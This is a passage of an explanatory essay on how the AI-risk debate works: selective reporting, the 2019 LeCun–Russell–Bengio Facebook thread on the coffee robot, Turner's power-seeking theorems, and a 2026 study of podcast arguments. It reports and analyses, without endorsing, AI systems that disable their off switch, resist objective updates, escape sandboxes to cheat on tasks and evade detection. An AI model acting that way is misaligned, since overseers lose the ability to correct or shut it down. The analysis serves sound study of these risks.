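Later research supports this mixed picture. In the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups reached a wrong consensus only in the complete network and only on the harder problems. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) identifies a different problem, that people with many contacts may wait for others to do the experiments. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) derives one effect that favours sparse networks and another that favours dense ones, so neither is always better. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, notes that a group can become less accurate even as its disagreement shrinks. Growing agreement among AI researchers would therefore be weak evidence that they were right, unless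 they reached it from somewhat independent evidence.

Real people also don't update like the simulated scientists. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, paid laboratory participants to guess a hidden fact from a private clue and their neighbours' earlier guesses. Participants reacted too little to new information, even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses. Such people would be harder to rush into a shared mistake than Zollman's scientists, but slower to correct one.

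More importantly for public debate, nobody in Zollman's model argues. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) observes that models of this type contain only "a very limited notion of 'argument'". C can tell D about a disappointing result, but D can't reply that C used the wrong dose. The groups in the psychology experiments were good at finding that kind of mistake. The simulations are a reason to worry about thousands of people reacting to the same striking result, but they are much weaker evidence against letting people criticize how someone obtained it.

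In a newer model, simulated scientists can discuss theories as well as data. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) uses the same dispute as Mill, phlogiston against oxygen. Eight scientists observed how much gas burning materials took up, and eight observed how the materials' mass changed. When they shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen, which was correct in the simulation.

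Honest people who talk to one another regularly can therefore keep disagreeing just because they study different things. This may be why an engineer who sees AI systems fail at simple tasks all day disagrees with a safety researcher who sees them deceive their testers. Under the model, numbers like p(doom) can also be useful, because someone's overall confidence can carry information that a list of predictions leaves out, at least if it reflects evidence that others haven't seen.

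### How true reports can mislead

So far everybody has shared their results honestly and in full. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds somebody who doesn't, based on the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, the industry's leaders agreed to fight the evidence on smoking with other science. The next year, their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized findings favourable to tobacco, some of which came from sound, independent research.

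In the model, scientists test two options as before. A separate group of policymakers runs no tests, starts out sceptical of the better option, and hears from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policymakers only those that happen to favour the worse option. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence over the scientists. Even so, under many settings the scientists become almost certain of the truth while the policymakers become almost certain of the opposite.

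This worked best when the true difference was small, when each study was small, and when policymakers heard from few scientists. Small studies help the propagandist because they are more likely to mislead by chance. In a variant, the propagandist pays for research and hides the unwelcome results. Suppose an option succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist can afford 1,000 trials. One large study would almost certainly favour that option. But if the propagandist calls each trial a separate study and publishes only the failures, policymakers will see about 450 studies and no successes.

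Adding scientists can make things worse if policymakers still hear from the same number of them, because the extra research mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. In Zollman's model, a slow consensus protected scientists from settling on the wrong answer. But it may harm the public when the propagandist is winning, because every additional round of debate gives them more misleading evidence.

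Someone with good intentions can have a similar effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. This kind of balance never improved their beliefs. A stage debate between one worried researcher and one sceptic has a similar structure. The comparison is limited, because in the model most of the evidence favours one side and the scientists end up agreeing, and neither is clearly true of AI risk.

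### Three true reports of failure

A small example shows how much it matters to know how someone chose what to share. Suppose hypothesis H is that a new safety technique works, meaning that it succeeds in each trial with probability 0.6. If H is false, that probability is 0.4. Each study has 10 trials, and a reader starts out 50% confident in H. Someone shares only studies with 4 or fewer successes, and the reader sees three of them, each with exactly 4.

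A trusting reader treats these as three ordinary studies. The result of one study multiplies the odds of H by

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9.

Three studies multiply them by (4/9)³, or about 0.088. Since the odds started at 1, the reader's confidence falls to 0.088/1.088, or about 8%.

A reader who knows the selection rule should ask what fraction of the studies this person would report have exactly 4 successes. If H is true, 16.6% of all studies have 4 or fewer successes and 11.1% have exactly 4, so the fraction is about 67%. If H is false, the figures are 63.3% and 25.1%, so the fraction is about 40%. Each report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.671/0.396, or about 1.69. Three reports multiply them by about 4.85, which raises the reader's confidence to 4.85/5.85, or about 83%.

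The same three reports are strong evidence against H for one reader and fairly good evidence for H for the other. The person sharing them never passes on a result better than 4 successes. If the technique didn't work, that person would have plenty of studies with 2 or 3 successes to share, so sharing only 4s may mean they are struggling to find bad news.

The 83% figure depends on the reader learning nothing from how many studies the person withheld. If the reader finds out the number withheld, it can matter more than the reports.

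| What the reader knows | Confidence in H after three reports of 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the selection | 8% |
| The rule, but not how many studies were withheld | 83% |
| The rule, and that no studies were withheld | 8% |
| The rule, and that 3 studies were withheld | 51% |
| The rule, and that 10 studies were withheld | 99.7% |

Knowing that evidence was filtered isn't a reason to believe the opposite of what it shows. If the three reports had shown 3 successes each, a reader who knew the rule would have lowered their confidence in H to about 30%, while a trusting reader's would have fallen further, to under 1%. Wrongly suspecting a filter also leads to errors. If the person had shared every study, a suspicious reader would end up 83% confident in H when the evidence supported 8%.

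When someone posts three alarming experiments or three embarrassing AI failures, it helps to ask whether they would have posted the opposite result and how many studies there were in total. Readers can learn both from a review that states its search rules and grades every study it finds, including the unhelpful ones, but usually not from a thread of examples, even if every example is true.

Readers can also protect themselves by getting evidence from more researchers, which helped the policymakers in the simulations. General distrust is riskier. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) presents another model, in which scientists treat evidence from others as uncertain. Weatherall and colleagues cite it as showing that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarized. If worried researchers and sceptics discount everything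 from each other, each side can miss the evidence that would correct its errors.

### When poor discussion becomes a danger itself

Getting a question wrong matters more when the mistake could be irreversible. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list impaired discussion, alongside unsafe development races, as one of the social conditions that could contribute to an AI catastrophe. They mean that trouble communicating about existential risk keeps people and institutions from assessing and addressing it together.

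Critch and Krueger describe several ways this could happen. Too many unreasonable warnings could lead people to ignore a reasonable one. The subject could become politicized, as climate change has, so that people's views follow their party. Sensational coverage and films could make the danger look like entertainment, and Critch and Krueger thought this had already put some academics off the subject. Researchers might also stop sharing safety work because they feared it contained dangerous information.

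Critch and Krueger didn't measure how common any of this was, so the risks they list are plausible but not established. They suggested monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to each other and to the public. They cite research arguing that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. They also suggested monitoring whether public and expert opinion agree. The UCL survey found such a gap between researchers and the British public, although it concerned AI in general.

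Reluctance to speak can distort a debate much as a propagandist does, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers have strong views, on one side or the other, and all of them post, but only 8 of the other 80 do. Readers will see 28 researchers, 71% of whom have strong views, compared with 20% of the whole group. They will overestimate how common strong views are in the field, even if every post is sincere and accurate.

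The propagandist model's assumptions fit social media fairly well. Most people there read about research without doing any, they follow a small share of the researchers, and many of the studies are small or ambiguous. Even without a deliberate campaign, engagement ranking and users who repost whatever suits them can filter the evidence. Reposts may also lead people to count the same study several times. But the simulated policymakers never hear from a critic, whereas anyone on X can reply to a post with the study it left out. People on X also filter the evidence in both directions, which helps only readers who follow both sides.

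Zollman's assumptions fit less well. A viral post does reach a large part of the field at once, as in his complete network, but his groups get stuck because everybody stops testing the better option. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep building and testing models whatever researchers conclude on X. Testing seems more likely to stop in unprofitable research, such as looking for a failure that most people have decided won't happen.

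The conditions under which the group experiments succeeded are hard to find online. Participants worked in small groups on a shared problem and could see when somebody had solved it. On social media, people can leave when they start losing the argument, and many write for their followers instead of the person they are answering. A thread comes closest to those conditions when a few people who disagree stay long enough to settle something checkable, such as whether the coffee robot's expected score rises when it presses the button.

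## What came of the Facebook threads between leading researchers?

In September 2019, Russell, LeCun, Bengio and Zador argued about the coffee robot on Facebook for long enough to make some progress. Nobody switched sides, but the dispute moved from whether machines would have a survival instinct to whether designers could give powerful machines the right objectives and correct any mistakes in time.

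### The 2019 thread, move by move

LeCun started the thread by posting a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece he and Zador had written for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence alone doesn't create this drive "any more than horns do". Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, they wrote, but AI never had to evolve, so it has no such instinct.

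A commenter named Elliot Olds replied that this missed the real worry. He argued that an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it would then stop making money. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this point directly. Russell then described the coffee robot, and added that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

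Bengio asked LeCun what he made of Russell's argument. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
3. They would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later, when unforeseen problems appeared.
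4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs expose it to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the dangerous one, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. In the passage he pasted, Russell called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and said that people had explained the matter to him "in very simple terms". The passage doesn't include the word "stupid", but it's easy to see why LeCun took it that way. LeCun insisted that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, which most of the experts in Field's survey could not have said. But he thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build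 superintelligence and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives".

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the robot's best option. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful would risk people retaliating or building other robots to protect themselves, while an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered with his sarcastic remark about 2 + 2 and added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. Zador later proposed a better problem, finding two numbers that add up to 4. He said the killer robot is like answering 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

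By this point they were also misreading one another. Russell had said the dangerous behaviour had nothing to do with emotions such as a will to survive. LeCun replied as though Russell had said such emotions would inevitably make machines dangerous, and nobody corrected him. LeCun then compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

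Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that people could build a coffee robot without human values, but asked why they would. Richard Mallah answered that an objective would need more caveats than anyone could write, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said that developers already build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", such as social media systems that maximize clicks.

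### Bengio's summaries and LeCun's list

Bengio then summarised both sides in order, which is unusual in a Facebook thread. LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build a drive to dominate into AI. Russell replied that dangerous behaviour could arise without one if the objective was imperfect. LeCun and Zador said that sensible rules would prevent this, but Russell doubted that anyone could write rules without gaps. LeCun and Zador would then add defensive robots. Russell hadn't answered that directly, but he had joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio inferred that Russell thought armed robots might make things worse.

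Bengio also suggested that the crux might be that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment and Russell wasn't, given the stakes. No one else used that number, so it tells us little about what they believed. But it shows how people could agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do, since even a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average.

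The summary gave people something specific to correct. Zador agreed with much of it and said that alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun objected that his defensive machines were more like police than soldiers, and would have power only over other AIs. He added that humanity has been correcting bad values for millennia, through education for children and laws for adults and companies. He argued that machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly.

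The insults mostly stopped after the summary, though one thread can't show that the summary was the reason. Bengio also joined the argument himself. He worried that a greedy person could misuse powerful AI even if alignment worked, and he raised a technical objection that was more useful than anything about the Terminator. LeCun had suggested that one powerful AI could set the objectives of another, a bit like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real data from the output of a second network. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that if the judge stays fixed, the other network just learns to produce one kind of output that the judge rates highly.

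The best evidence in the thread came from Facebook, LeCun's own employer. To show that people can fix bad objectives, LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that wasn't very intelligent but had enormous influence. The example is evidence against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would make such a mistake, though it also supports his claim that people can correct it afterwards.

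LeCun had also written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anybody had explicitly designed climate change. LeCun answered the point about Facebook but not that one. He finished with a list of things on which he thought they might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Designers must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives.
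- They must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- They should be able to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

LeCun thought the remaining risk was accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Russell didn't reply to the list, at least in the copy that survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Bengio replied that as agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more harm. People might then have little time to react.

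### Who was right about the coffee robot?

Most of the thread fits into the earlier calculation, in which the coffee is worth 1 point, a person switches the robot off with probability *p*, and disabling that person costs it *c* points. To include Zador's objection, suppose that people also retaliate and stop the robot with probability *r* if it disables someone. Then:

- leaving the person alone earns 1 − *p* points on average
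- disabling the person earns 1 − *r* − *c* points on average

The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever *r* + *c* is less than *p*. Each researcher made a claim about a different part of that condition.

| Case | *p* | *c* | *r* | Leave the person alone | Disable the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: no safeguard and no retaliation | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | **1.00** |
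| Zador: people retaliate | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| LeCun: a strong safeguard | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| Safeguards exist but are too weak | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | **0.93** |

Russell was right when *c* and *r* are zero, but wrong to say that nobody could address the point. LeCun addressed it by raising *c*, and Zador by raising *r*. LeCun's defensive machines would also raise *r*. LeCun correctly replied that the robot stops caring after it delivers the coffee, but the danger arises before then, and Olds' stock market AI has no such stopping point.

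The practical question is how likely designers are to get *c* right. This is harder than it looks, partly because the right value depends on the task. With *p* at 0.10, a penalty of 0.50 protects the person from a robot carrying one coffee. If the robot is carrying ten, it loses 1 point on average (0.10 × 10) by leaving the person alone, so the same penalty is too small.

The penalty also has to cover every way of avoiding the switch. If the designers penalize disabling the person but forget about Zador's force field, the robot can build the force field without penalty. If there were 100 such methods, and designers had an independent 99% chance of dealing with each one correctly, they would deal with all of them only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). These numbers are made up, and good designers would try to penalize any interference with the switch instead of listing methods one by one. But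 then the machine has to recognise interference in forms nobody has thought of, which is close to what Mallah meant about caveats.

LeCun answered that designers can update the objective when something goes wrong. This is a strong reply if the machine lets them. But a robot with *p* at 0.10, *c* at 0.01 and no fear of retaliation will disable the person, with an expected score of 0.99 points. If its designers raise *c* to 0.50, it will leave the person alone and expect 0.90. Judged by its present objective, it loses 0.09 points from the update, so a robot that could foresee the update would have a small reason to prevent it. The disagreement LeCun identified at the end is whether real systems will reason like this and be able to act on it.

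The participants never estimated how likely any of this was. Bengio came closest when he wrote that the outcome depended on whether people could handle misalignment. He thought the answer was unclear, but that it was reasonable to hope they would.

### Did the argument get better?

The thread was most useful for exposing unstated assumptions. In his example, Russell assumed an objective without safeguards. LeCun assumed in his reply that designers would add the right safeguards, and Zador assumed in his that humans could fight back. A careful reader could find all three assumptions by the end of the thread, which wasn't possible from the *Scientific American* article or the *Vanity Fair* interview.

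Precision improved less. Russell's toy problem was exact, and LeCun explained where he disagreed with Russell much more clearly in his closing list than in his opening post. But the argument relied heavily on words like "stupid", "easily avoidable" and "high risk", which nobody defined. One later commenter complained that LeCun had called catastrophe unlikely without saying what he meant, and wrote that if he meant a 20% chance, there was a problem even on his own view.

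The researchers corrected some of each other's errors, but not all. LeCun corrected Bengio's comparison of defensive AIs with the military, and Bengio pointed out the weakness in the discriminator idea. But nobody in the thread corrected LeCun's misreading of Russell on emotions or his claim that specialized machines always beat general ones. A reader questioned the claim about specialized machines only after someone had copied the thread elsewhere.

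There is little sign that anyone changed their mind. LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence, but he had already mentioned unforeseen behaviour in his third reply, so this was not clearly a concession. Seven years later, Forlini (2026) reported that he was still unworried, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Bengio did become much more worried, but in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post he dated his realisation to 2023, so the thread probably had little to do with it.

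The range of opinion was better than in most public debates. Two sceptics and one very worried researcher took part, along with Bengio, who was concerned but hopeful, and Rossi, who said she was more optimistic than Russell about alignment. They were people who happened to see LeCun's post and chose to answer, so they weren't a representative sample.

The effect on bystanders is the hardest to judge, because the bystanders themselves disagreed about it.

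### A reader's verdict: confused but important

More than a year later, users of the forum LessWrong considered the copied thread for a collection of the best posts of 2019. One of them was Alexander Turner, who had been studying instrumental convergence as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He called the debate "really, really confused". He didn't think it had significantly changed anyone's mind or was very illuminating, and he warned that it might disorient newcomers. He voted against including it, though he called it "clearly historically important".

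Turner's main complaint was that nobody had stated the question properly. He argued that the participants should have fixed an environment and a set of beliefs about the machine's possible objectives, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy. In the coffee example, that means asking how likely *r* + *c* is to be less than *p*. This is a good criticism, though a little harsh on LeCun and Bengio, who got fairly close to that question without the formal terms.

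Other readers instead found the thread useful for understanding the sceptics. Rob Bensinger, who nominated it, didn't think it stood up well on its own, but thought it could help people in AI safety understand why the rest of the field wasn't converging on their concerns. Another reader came away thinking that sceptics expect alignment to be easy, and control to be easy enough to patch any gaps. The man who copied the thread defended it as the first time he had seen these people really have this conversation.

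These verdicts are compatible. The thread is a poor introduction to instrumental convergence but, as Turner himself accepted, a good record of what some famous researchers believed about it.

The comments also contain a better example of someone changing their mind than the thread does. LeCun had argued that instrumental goals must be weak, because orangutans, which aren't social animals, don't try to dominate others. Turner held this up as an example of bad reasoning. When another user asked what was wrong with it, Turner explained that orangutans show only that some minds don't seek power, not that instrumental goals are weak in general. But he admitted that LeCun's argument was close to a very good point. If designers are trying to build machines that don't seek power, why expect the result to resemble humans more than orangutans? On reflection, he wrote, he wouldn't have singled out LeCun's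 remark for such strong ridicule. A third user then pointed out that male orangutans sometimes fight to the death.

### What Turner proved

Turner began trying to prove instrumental convergence in the summer of 2019, before LeCun posted his article, and wished he had finished in time for the debate. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) first appeared that December, and Turner later rewrote it substantially. The paper cites both the *Scientific American* article and the Facebook thread when describing the view that people worry about power-seeking because they imagine machines to be like humans.

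Turner and colleagues studied simplified worlds called Markov decision processes. Such a world has a fixed list of states, some actions the agent can take in each state, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number of points. They asked which action is best under most reward functions, rather than what the agent does under one.

Suppose an agent can go left and be shut down for good, or go right and then choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. If it maximizes only its long-run average reward, its best choice is the ending with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Going right is therefore best in 75% of cases, even though nobody programmed the agent to avoid shutdown.

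The general theorem works the same way. If the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of all those on the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger side as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single outcome that the agent can't leave, so the best strategy under most reward functions is to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the normal score.

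Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it roughly by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent averages ½ in a state it can't leave and ⅔ when it can choose between two states to stay in. They also proved that their definition doesn't guarantee that seeking power is best. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions.

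The theorem counters LeCun and Zador's claim that a machine needs something like an evolved instinct before it will try to survive, but not LeCun's point about safeguards. A sensible designer would aim for exactly the 6 cases in which the agent accepts shutdown, and counting those cases doesn't show how often the designer would succeed. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although doing so may be hard. They also cautioned that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results didn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

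In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They showed that many kinds of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience, have similar tendencies as long as changing a setting such as the reward can redirect their behavior.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined several such results and argued that they don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the case for catastrophe needs. In the three-room example, an agent that prefers a room to being shut down is seeking a little power, but it isn't disempowering humanity.

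Turner himself later had stronger doubts. He decided that thinking about optimal strategies at all had been a mistake. In modern training, he argued, reward mostly determines how strongly training reinforces what the system just did, and the trained system doesn't necessarily want the reward. He also distrusted arguments that count possible systems and assume training will produce the most common kind. By that logic, a neural network trained to fit its data should almost always fail on new examples, but in practice many do well. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems, although he still thought they revealed something about agents that do have goals.

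LeCun had made a related point in the thread, telling Russell that existing AI systems optimize an objective during training and then carry out their task without any regard to it. Russell's argument concerned systems that keep optimizing a fixed objective while they act, which he thought covered nearly all AI. Whether training produces such a system was a crux of their disagreement, but it came up only near the end of the discussion. Turner's later view on this question is closer to LeCun's than his review might suggest.

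### LeCun and Bengio again, in 2026

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio disagreed in public about whether AI should have goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's side. He had heard that Bengio, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, wanted AI systems to make predictions without any goal, like idealised scientists, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun wrote that he disagreed "with the whole premise". He argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that designers should build AI that can only pursue the goals people give it, within safety guardrails.

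LeCun's summary captured only part of Bengio's proposal, which also allowed for AI systems that do more than predict. In a talk a few months earlier, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a scientist who only tries to understand data and has no preferences about how the world turns out, but he added that people could later use the predictions to plan experiments. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the same design, in which the core model would have no agenda and developers could build more capable systems on top of it or use it to oversee AI agents.

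LeCun and Bengio were also using "objective" in different senses. A weather model's training objective is to make its errors small. It doesn't prefer sunshine to rain, but farmers still find it useful. Bengio can accept that a predictor needs a training objective and still refuse to give it preferences about the world. So LeCun's claim that every useful system has an objective is true if he means a training objective, but doubtful if he means preferences about the world.

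LeCun named one point of agreement, that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He said this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio had nearly the opposite concern. In an April interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), he said that AIs "have goals that we did not put in", and compared training one to raising a baby tiger without knowing what kind of adult it will become.

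Their designs may be easier to combine than their posts suggest. LeCun's machine has to obey its guardrails, so something must first work out whether an action would break them, and a trustworthy predictor without an agenda would be good at that. The strict guardrails also change the coffee calculation. If the robot can't do anything forbidden, *c* is in effect infinite and nobody has to choose a number, though somebody still has to make sure that the ban covers the force field.

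By the autumn they had real incidents to argue about. On 11 September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test AI. The title is LeCun's opinion of Dario Amodei, so the tone had improved little in seven years.

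Both explanations can be true, because an escape requires a gap in the sandbox and an agent that tries to use it. In 2019, LeCun had said that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent bad behaviour, and that better defences would catch whatever got through. The incidents count against the first claim, at least for the systems and safeguards that companies were using. They count less against the second, since a better sandbox might have stopped the agents. They don't show that accidental behaviour can threaten humanity's survival, which is what LeCun denied most firmly. Fixing sandboxes reduces escapes but doesn't explain why agents attempt them. To test LeCun's explanation, companies could publish how often agents try to escape and fail.

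## What do the two sides disagree about once their arguments are written out?

The two sides mostly disagree about what will happen and what would cause it, and less often about present facts or values. This is the main finding of *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which writes out the arguments in hundreds of interviews step by step, including the steps speakers skipped, and then looks for places where two arguments can't both be right. A patient reader can do the same for one Facebook thread.

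### How the study took the arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues used the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which the computer scientist interviews guests for two or three hours at a time. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, apart from two they couldn't get. That is too much for a few people to analyse by hand, so they used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude models did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

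They sorted the premises into five types:

- **Factual:** what is or was true, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely".
- **Forecast:** what will be true, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually".
- **Causal:** what leads to what, such as "a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, like a spam filter".
- **Definitional:** what a word covers, such as "a claim nobody can test is speculation, not science".
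- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad, such as "replacing human company with AI is undesirable".

A typical argument had five premises, and 76% of conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated over 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and about 40% of their definitions and value judgments unsaid. People tend to skip what seems obvious to them, so a listener who disagrees with an unstated premise may never notice it.

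The models filled the gaps in each guest's argument with whatever it needed, on the assumption that the guest meant to be coherent. This generous reading may sometimes produce a better argument than the one the guest had in mind.

There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same person, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then listed the incompatible claims in each pair and called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

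### What separates optimists from pessimists

The table shows the results for existential risk. The definitional figures are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | Research and critical tests |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | New evidence as it arrives |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | Collecting data |
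| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | Negotiation or reframing |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% | Agreeing on what words mean |

Forecasts' share of the disagreements is more than twice their share of the premises, while for facts it is about half.

The low figure for facts needs careful interpretation because speakers often use facts as background that nobody would dispute, such as Yampolskiy's premise that perpetual motion machines are impossible. A debate can contain many such facts without the two sides agreeing about the ones that matter. But the result is evidence against the idea that optimists and pessimists mainly want different things. A separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, reached a similar conclusion.

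Other arguments about AI have a different structure. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements, and only 37% of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other. On human relationships, only 26% did. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with its product made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected to AI on dating apps because he values real human interaction. He didn't contest measurements of users' moods, and more accurate ones wouldn't answer his objection. Values and definitions caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement about relationships, but there were too few arguments to rule out chance.

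Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories on each side. Fourteen pessimistic arguments, from 12 speakers, described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. On the other side, 10 speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six arguments repeated LeCun's 2019 point that a designed machine lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. They think the underlying question is whether AI is a product whose makers can foresee its behaviour or a process that outruns them. This resembles the split between the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views in Field's survey.

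### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Two of the podcast's guests were LeCun, in episode 416, and Yampolskiy, in episode 431. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between their arguments, three of them roots:

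1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
2. If one AI goes rogue, can well-behaved AIs stop it, so that people can recover?
3. New technologies have always led to countermeasures. Does that pattern hold if the first failure could be the last?

The models classified the other four disagreements as ones that would disappear if the two men settled the first. They include whether designers can reliably build obedience into an AI, and whether a better AI is also a safer one.

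The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* and *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* suggest a slightly different answer. The second and third root disagreements both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that humanity gets no second chance, so they are almost the same. The first doesn't seem to be a root at all. Yampolskiy told Fridman that "we can definitely keep up for a while", just not indefinitely. When Fridman suggested that the dangers might take decades to arrive, not years, Yampolskiy said he could "go with that" if it was their only disagreement. He does worry about sudden jumps, such as a model that becomes superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run. But slow progress alone wouldn't reassure him, because he doubts safeguards that work on weaker systems will keep working on much stronger ones.

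Their conclusions are also closer than they look. LeCun said there would be no mathematical proof that a system is safe, and that guardrails would sometimes fail and need correcting. Someone could believe both that nobody can guarantee AI's safety, just as nobody can guarantee that a plane won't crash, and that people overstate the danger. LeCun called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone. He compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades without any general theory of safety. Yampolskiy's standard, by contrast, is software with no bugs on the first try or for the next hundred years.

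A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the chance of an AI failure that nobody can recover from is 1% in the first year. LeCun would surely choose a much lower number, but the trend matters as much as the starting point:

- If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the total over a century is about 63%.
- If engineers learn from smaller failures, as LeCun expects, and the yearly chance halves every decade, the total is about 18%.
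- If smarter systems are harder to control, as Yampolskiy expects, and the yearly chance doubles every decade, the total reaches about 96% within 50 years.

A better root question might be whether safeguards get more or less reliable as systems become more capable. Researchers can start studying that now by applying the same safeguards to weaker and stronger models and counting the failures.

The seven disagreements also leave out one of the pair's most direct clashes, because the models compared only one argument from each man. Fridman read out a post in which LeCun argued that people build AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy answered that developers no longer design these systems in detail, but supply data and computing power and let the model grow like a plant, which they then spend years examining. He said that he couldn't make a case for LeCun, but a few minutes later called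 him "completely right" about the history of open-source software.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

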